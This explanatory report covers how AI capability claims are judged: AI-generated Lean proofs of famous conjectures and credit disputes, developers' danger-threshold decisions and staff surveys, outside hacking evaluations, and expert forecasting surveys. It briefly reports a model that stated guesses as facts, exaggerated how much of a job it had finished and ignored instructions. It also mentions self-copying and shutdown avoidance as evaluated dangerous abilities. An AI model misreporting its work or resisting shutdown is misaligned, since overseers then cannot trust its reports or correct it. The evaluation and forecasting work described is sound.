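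The committee accepted the proof, but Douglas and colleagues explained on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim had been "a bit too weak" to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

Checking whether a proof was valid was easy because a computer could do it. Riemann took one day and Yang–Mills took two weeks or more, probably mostly because experts had vetted the Riemann statement beforehand but had to strengthen the Yang–Mills statement.

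### Whose proof it was

A Lean file contains no reliable record of where its ideas came from. That became a serious problem with Navier–Stokes, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had been working on closely related equations. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that other people had solved two of Clay's prize problems. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether the company had then followed a direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work, and whether private material from Codex, its coding tool, had contributed.

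OpenAI denied using the pair's work and said it had not looked at their data. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the "Sparks" paper before joining the company, said its model had solved the related Euler equations by an entirely different method. But Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, and that Bubeck said the model developed it over the weekend, after Buckmaster believes the news had reached OpenAI. The company also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. This resembles the dispute over contaminated benchmarks, except that the material that may have leaked is unpublished research, so outsiders can't search for it.

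Publishing Lean code early at least shows who had a proof by a given date. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had already posted code that anyone could check, while OpenAI had described its proof only on a press call. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observed that mathematicians were starting to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they could explain it properly.

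Experts also disagree about how much the AI did without human help. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found the route. A reader of Computational Complexity argued that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems the available tools can solve and which approach to try. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided Claude for months, though he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). We can't tell from the proof what Claude would have done with a less able guide, or with none. Giving the model a comparable problem and no expert help could help establish how close AI is to doing research unaided.

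OpenAI's release of 377 results on 6 October offers some evidence, since most came from a single prompt. But only about a third had formal proofs, so people had to check roughly 250 in other ways. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected to the whole exercise: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It pointed out that an advisory group from which OpenAI claimed legitimacy had told companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models.

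### Whether a proof nobody understands is enough

For some purposes, a certificate is enough. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition without understanding why the hypothesis is true. But they also want proofs to give them ideas. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Tao told the New York Times that famous problems are "lighthouses" that attract people's efforts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand, but thought mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean and would need years to extract the ideas.

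Readers of Computational Complexity argued over a comparison with Grigori Perelman, the first person to solve one of Clay's problems. One asked whether he had advanced science or just solved the problem. Another replied that he had done both, because his techniques had found other uses. That suggests a fair but slow way to judge the AI proofs, which is to see whether their methods help with anything else.

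A day after the release of the Riemann proof, Rubinstein had written a 164-page guide to the argument with the help of three companies' AI tools. A day later he had extended the guide to 265 pages. It reduces the main step to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, and it does not yet explain the whole argument.

Agreeing that the proof was correct also did not settle what it implied about AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people could always discount an impressive feat by deciding that the task had been easier than it looked. He now thinks this proof is different. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the mathematical result that would be the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035.

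Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. Whether he is right about improving AI depends largely on how much of AI research can be tested that way. A developer can quickly measure whether a change makes a program faster, but will find it much harder to tell whether a new training method will make a future model more trustworthy. Someone who thinks most of the important work is hard to test can accept that the proof is correct and still reject the warning.

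### What could carry over to judging AI

Buzzard's practice of publishing the questions first would be the easiest to copy. Before a model exists, testers could announce the harness, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a pass. When OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness deleted its model's reasoning, ARC Prize took 36 days to publish scores for both set-ups. An agreement beforehand could have saved most of that time.

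A fixed statement is harder to provide. People can state precisely whether a model broke into a particular computer, but experts have not vetted any definition of "able to automate AI research" the way they vetted Mathlib's statement. The Yang–Mills committee needed stronger tests even for an idea physicists had used for decades. The Navier–Stokes episode suggests also paying people to look for ways to meet a proposed criterion without fulfilling its purpose, then revising the wording before a decision depends on it.

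Only some claims about AI abilities can be checked publicly as easily as the Riemann proof. Finding that proof took months of work with a leading model, but anyone with a powerful enough computer could check it without trusting Anthropic or having access to Claude. With a benchmark score, outsiders have to rerun the model or trust whoever ran it. Some abilities do produce something others can check, such as a faster algorithm or an attack that works on a test machine, and one good example is enough to show that the model, with whatever help it had, could do the task.

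Failing to produce an example shows much less than producing one. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the lack of a proof gave forecasters almost no information about how close one was. Before releasing a model, a developer often wants to know that it cannot do something, but no equivalent of Lean can certify this.

Testers also couldn't publish some of the most convincing evidence, such as a working attack on software that people still use. They might instead let a few specialists examine it privately and then report what it establishes, as the Yang–Mills committee did. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay before release is useful, but after criticism of their secrecy they concluded that a group should not set such a policy for itself. Because physicists had not yet agreed on a policy, they released the rest of OpenAI's material in the meantime, marked as unassessed.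 Their concern would apply even more strongly to a panel that a developer had chosen to judge its own model.

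## Judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

Developers already have to judge whether their own models are dangerous, usually before many outsiders have used them. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. These thresholds don't depend on a definition of AGI, but someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed one, and what to do while nobody is sure.

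### Acting on proof or on doubt

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to strengthen its protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The policy therefore required safeguards until testers had shown that a model wasn't dangerous, whereas a policy could instead require them only after testers had shown that it was.

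The choice matters most when experts disagree. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold and another thinks there is a 60% chance. If the policy requires proof that the model has crossed it, nothing happens, because neither expert is sure. If the policy requires the developer to rule the danger out, the safeguards go on even while the experts still disagree, because neither of them can rule it out.

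The safeguards are worth having if p × H is greater than B, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H is the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and B is the burden of the safeguards. This means p must be greater than B/H. If the harm is 100 times the burden, p only has to be above 1%, and both experts should favour acting. If the harm is only three times the burden, p has to be above a third, and the experts disagree again. A rule-out standard is therefore much easier to defend when it triggers light safeguards than when it triggers something drastic, such as a long halt to development.

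### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic used the rule when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had this ability. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside experts reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore released it with the stricter protections as a precaution.

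The company gave a good reason for not waiting for proof. The closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell whether the model has crossed it, so a policy that required proof would be slowest for models near the threshold, where it matters most.

Anthropic had also decided in advance, after testing its previous model, to apply the new protections to its next leading model whether or not that model turned out to need them. It wanted the protections working before they were necessary, and expected to find faults in the first version. They included separate AI models that screened conversations, at first only for help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

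Anthropic acknowledged that the screening would sometimes block legitimate questions and would use extra computing power. These drawbacks grew as the company extended its safeguards. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a weaker model answered any question the filters caught. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that some of the questions were harmless. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as quite sensitive and sometimes frustrating. The average probably understates the nuisance for biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work looks most like what the filters are meant to catch.

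A precaution can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it is hard to prove that a model can't do something. The strictness of the standard also depends on what the developer counts as ruling out a danger. Anthropic's attempts to judge whether its models could do AI research show how much discretion this gives a developer.

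### When the research tests stopped helping

The ability to automate AI research is the closest thing in these policies to a decisive threshold. Until early 2026, Anthropic had two levels for it. A model would reach the first, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the second, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic first relied on sets of research tasks. A model that failed them probably couldn't replace a researcher, but one that passed might still lack other things a researcher needs. One set had a pass mark of 0.6. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 later that year.

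Opus 4.6 passed most of the remaining tests in February 2026. One test required it to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The company reported that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness but only 190-fold with the usual one. It concluded that it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", and based its decision mainly on a survey of its own staff.

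### Asking the staff

Anthropic had run such surveys since Opus 4. In the first two, it asked people who had spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work whether it could completely automate a junior researcher. For Opus 4.6, it asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it.

| Model | Staff asked | Answers | Follow-up |
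|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | None said yes | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | None said it had crossed the threshold, but two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 11 said unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | Anthropic contacted the last five, then reported "0 of 16" |
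| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 said already possible, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | None |

Anthropic had some reason to question the five worrying answers about Opus 4.6. Several of the people who gave them had also given conflicting answers, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. The company contacted all five and said they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it doesn't report contacting any of the 11 who gave reassuring answers, so if some of them had misread the question too, it would have gone unnoticed.

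For the first survey, Anthropic had decided to consider automation ruled out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of its effect on their productivity was less than a threefold increase. The original answers about Opus 4.6 would have met that standard without any follow-up, since five of 16 participants (31%) thought it could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate was a doubling. But by then the company had dropped the standard, and it said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" about a model that had crossed the threshold.

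Mythos Preview would probably have failed the old standard. Only five of 18 people gave worrying answers, but when Anthropic surveyed technical staff about their productivity, the geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold, though the median could have been lower. Anthropic didn't follow up with the five people this time, but it suspected that their answers would soften after a conversation, as such answers had in February.

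### METR's review

The evaluation group METR examined the February survey with access to the questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that "0 of 16" was wrong because one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question a second time. METR expected the company to correct this in its risk report.

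METR had a more serious objection to the choice of answers. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model would meet the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a number.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff were told in the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the follow-up conversations minor problems and saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of what the five said.

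It also argued that Anthropic was wrong to ask whether AI could completely replace researchers. AI could speed up research enormously without doing so, if it did all the coding and experiments while people chose the direction.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The two organisations therefore reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and METR's main reason, the months of use, was not available on the day of release.

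METR's review took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April. It didn't apply to Mythos Preview, a stronger model whose assessment Anthropic had published on 7 April. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it. METR wants to limit such rights to the removal of sensitive details.

### Whether people can tell how much AI helps them

METR distrusted the survey partly because of an experiment it had run in 2025. It asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

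METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that more recent models speed programmers up materially instead of slowing them down. But METR no longer considers the original method reliable. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some withheld tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. AI presumably helped most with those tasks, so the experiment would have underestimated its benefits.

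The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's fourfold figure is right, only that people can be badly wrong about this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the figure was supposed to mean. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would gain as much from the model as if each of its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. The rest of the title says that, if this were true, the author would "radically shorten" their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. METR later said it suspected the estimates were too high.

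Anthropic argued that even a real fourfold productivity gain wouldn't speed up progress much, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times as much extra productivity as its staff had reported, or roughly a 40-fold gain. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by only about 30%. This conclusion depends heavily on the exponent, since a fourfold gain would double the pace if the exponent were 0.5.

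### How the latest cards decide

By April 2026 Anthropic had replaced its two levels with a single threshold. A model can reach it by substituting for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Replacing one junior researcher no longer counts, although the company had asked its staff about that and had found it hard to rule out in February.

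The burden of proof seems to have shifted too. In 2025 Anthropic had to act unless it could show that a model was well below a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, says that the threshold for automated research "is met if we determine" that either condition holds. Read literally, this means the company doesn't have to act until it has proof that a model has met the threshold.

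In the September card, the company relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model every day. Staff had found that the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a job it had finished and ignored important instructions, and that it wasn't close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. The card doesn't report a staff survey, and the company had stopped running the old research tests because recent models were beating the best human results on many of them.

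Anthropic used one new test with a clear standard. The model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

For the second condition, the company looked for signs that AI was doubling its pace of progress. Some of the measures it used are in a public index, but many are secret. It found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. But it said it was less confident than in earlier reports and was seeing "early signs of potential acceleration". It also said its measures would not easily detect a very recent change.

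METR also tested Mythos 5.1. It had ten business days of access, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR found the model particularly strong on tasks with quick, clear feedback and below expert level on tasks that needed judgement. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate a leading research project lasting several weeks.

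This is a reasonable case that the model was below the threshold in September. But much of it depends on impressions that outsiders can't check, from people whose company is deciding whether to sell the model. Anthropic said in April that the basis for its judgement was hard to make "legible". The argument has since become more heated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the next card in November under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

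### Is progress speeding up?

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a company, so they look for acceleration in what models can do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced in 2025. METR records how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model takes. METR found that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

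The error bars on METR's estimates widened as models improved. Its first estimate of the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, which is four doublings, or more than two years of progress at seven months per doubling. METR had too few long tasks that the model failed, so it couldn't determine that length precisely. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood around the chart "from feverish to panicked".

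Someone who already expected rapid progress could point to the 14.5-hour figure, and a sceptic could point out that the data also fitted six hours. Both would be reading the chart correctly. Only longer tasks would settle the disagreement, and those are expensive to write and to time.

Other measures disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four in April and found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared METR's measure with indices from Epoch and Anthropic that each combine many benchmarks into one number. The two indices gave different impressions of recent progress. His best guess was that they differed because Anthropic's contained more programming tasks, while mathematics had more influence on Epoch's.

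Anthropic's index jumped with Mythos Preview. The index had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company set the start of the recent period. Taken alone, that acceleration could have meant that the threshold for a doubling was close. The company said that it had interviewed the researchers responsible and that the gains came from human work done without much help from AI. It conceded that it could offer little public evidence for this because the details were secret.

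Later models partly settled the matter. By September Anthropic had several more points on the graph, and they rose at about the old rate from a higher level. It concluded that Mythos Preview had been a single jump, which fits its explanation in April. But this pattern took almost five months to see, and a real acceleration would have looked the same at first.

### Cyberattacks, where outside tests helped

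Experts have come closer to agreeing about hacking, although Anthropic at first had no threshold for it. Anthropic said in the system card for Opus 4.5 that it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. In April 2026 it nevertheless decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find unknown flaws in real software and often turn them into working attacks. It gave access to selected companies and open-source projects so they could fix their software first.

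Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought a general release would have been "chaos", and noted that no developer had held back a model from the public in this way since OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. Sceptics could easily point to that precedent. Anthropic also stood to gain from a reputation for having built something so powerful, and most people couldn't try the model themselves.

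The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos Preview on a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps. It was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. This made it hard to dismiss Anthropic's announcement as publicity. But the network was weakly protected and nobody was defending it, and the model failed on a second network that simulated industrial equipment.

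Both of the remaining doubts weakened within months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that an OpenAI model had reached a similar level, so the ability didn't appear only in one company's account of its own product. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the newest models were ahead of even that trend.

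OpenAI did have a threshold, which its policy calls "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and it strengthened its safeguards and security to match. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the threshold.

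Outside results left some room for doubt. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was plainly much better than Sol. But it failed most of the hard challenges and all of the elite ones, so someone could reasonably ask whether it met a definition that includes the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems".

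In April, people could still doubt whether a model's reported hacking ability was real at all. Irregular's results left a much narrower question, whether that ability extended to the best-defended targets, and further tests could answer it.

OpenAI added safeguards when it couldn't rule the danger out, so it didn't have to wait for the answer. If its policy had required proof of danger, the same doubts would have been a reason not to add them.

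Companies still define their levels differently. Two days before Astra came out, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for hacking, partly because it had not yet seen the model develop new methods of attack. Because the definitions differ, a government can't use the two models' ratings to judge which was more dangerous, but the UK AI Security Institute could find out by testing both on the same network.

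No one has built an equivalent for automated research. An attack on a test network either succeeds or fails, usually within hours or days, and a government can run the same test on every company's models. It may take months to tell whether a model has good research judgement, and the best evidence of faster progress is in companies' private records. METR (2026) noted in July that most good benchmarks for improving AI training methods either don't compare models with people or compare them only with what people manage in 8 or 40 hours. A model could do well on these benchmarks and still contribute little to the highly optimised work at a leading company.

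## What surveys and structured debates show about whether experts converge

Tests that outsiders could run narrowed the dispute about hacking within months. No single test covers the broader questions, such as when AI will be able to do most jobs or whether it might wipe out humanity. But researchers have surveyed experts about these questions for years, and have twice had people with opposing views debate them for weeks or months. The results give some idea of whether experts who see the same evidence come to agree.

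### Similar dates for different questions

In October 2023 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, as Aguilera Briones recounts. A year earlier the 50% date had been 2060. Others in the 2023 survey estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 2116. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks. Both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would adopt. The 69-year difference therefore seems to come mostly from the wording.

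In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association didn't ask for a date, so the 76% could include people who expected AGI by 2030 after one more good idea. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models had become common only a few months earlier, and people could count them as more scaling or as something new. If a developer reached AGI by adding a better memory to a language model, respondents on both sides could say they had been right.

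The most recent dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026. They come from LEAP, a panel that the institute surveys repeatedly over three years. Its members include AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. In April and May, panelists estimated when AGI would arrive. AGI here meant a commercially available AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

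Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%, if it arrived this century. Her overall chances would be 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065. She would reach an even chance around 2057, seven years later than the headline date.

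The superforecasters and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 both gave 2047, but for different milestones. The researchers were forecasting machines that could do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than people. The superforecasters left out physical work and allowed a much higher cost. Their milestone should come sooner, so giving it the same date suggests that they expected slower progress than the researchers did.

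### Forecasting what a panel will say

Panelists answering LEAP's question were in effect forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. This gives the institute a way to score the answers later, since AGI has no accepted test. But a panelist who expected AGI in 2035, followed by ten years of argument about whether it had arrived, should answer 2045. The question is the closest these surveys come to a forecast of agreement itself, but the answers don't separate the time panelists expect AGI to take from the time they expect experts to need to recognize it.

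An early LEAP survey had already asked a question of this kind. Panelists predicted whether the panel would later classify AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first reported the answers as if they were the chances of each outcome. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that the answers would differ from those chances even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

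Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 5% to say so anyway. The most likely result is that 5% of the panel will choose "rapid". The average result is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%. She could reasonably answer 5% or 22%, depending on how she read the question, and neither is her own estimate of 20%. titotal also thought that many panelists had probably misread the long, complicated question. The institute corrected its wording but said the main findings still held.

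Summarising even an accurate survey can start a dispute. In February 2026 the institute published panelists' forecasts of when AI would beat ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views and that the full report differed greatly from the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but anyone could check its complaint against the full report.

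### Moving together without meeting

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from a question that the institute repeated after nine months. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. These are the average ratings from people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
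|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Averages can converge even when individuals don't, and over the same nine months 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, although all of them could follow the same news.

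Individual forecasters' AGI dates also tend to move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks named people's published forecasts. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier, and Chollet did the same after Astra. The evidence seems to have been strong enough to shift people who disagreed with each other. But if one person moves from 2030 to 2028 and another from 2050 to 2048, they are still 20 years apart.

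Panelists agreed much more about the near future. The institute asked how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of 2026, at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, already close to all three year-end forecasts.

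The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that benchmark results in late 2025 were already outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations. A government that waited for experts to agree could therefore get a consensus that underestimated the pace of progress. The groups disagreed about longer tasks. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

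### The same view of today, different views of 2030

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions. Respondents said when they expected AI to be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of staff and only 39% of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

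The public's figure excludes people who answered "don't know". A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 12–21% gave that answer, depending on the question, and that staff did not have that option. So probably between 31% and 34% of all adults asked about a Nobel-level discovery expected one. Among those with an opinion, the share rose from 39% to 44% when the pollsters repeated the question in September, the month of Astra's release and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

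The groups differed just as much about their own jobs. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, compared with 28% among US workers. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore don't think the two groups disagree about how the labour market works, and point instead to their different experience with AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but only 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

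That is plausible, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join Anthropic, and they profit if they are right. The survey can't separate these explanations. It does show that people can largely agree about what today's AI is like and still expect very different things within four years. METR had met the same problem among forecasters. Because people still disagreed about what measurements of AI's research ability implied, it ran a pilot survey with eight experts and ten superforecasters, described in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025).

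### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

Surveys usually record what people think before anyone has challenged them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people's views change after a challenge. In its 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and explaining their reasons, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

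One possible reason was that people hadn't engaged with each other seriously enough. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results the following year. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

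For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median answers:

| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
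| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe barely changed, and many did not attribute the changes they did make to the arguments they heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Both groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all valuable mental work this century, but the sceptics thought AI would then take centuries to displace humanity and that killing everyone would remain difficult.

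Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair. Progress on many ordinary AI abilities, which most benchmarks measure, did not seem to be a strong crux.

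The institute points out that a much better crux may not exist. If people could already foresee that an answer would bring them together, they should be closer now. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worried expert at 20% thinks METR has a 50% chance of finding the dangerous abilities. She would move to 26% if it did and to 14% if it didn't, which averages 20%. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks the chance is 10%, and would move to 0.75% or 0.05%, which averages 0.12%. Neither expects to change their own mind on average. But she expects him to end up at 0.4% on average, more than three times his present estimate, and he expects her to fall to about 15%. Both can sincerely support the same test because each expects it to move the other's estimate closer to their own.

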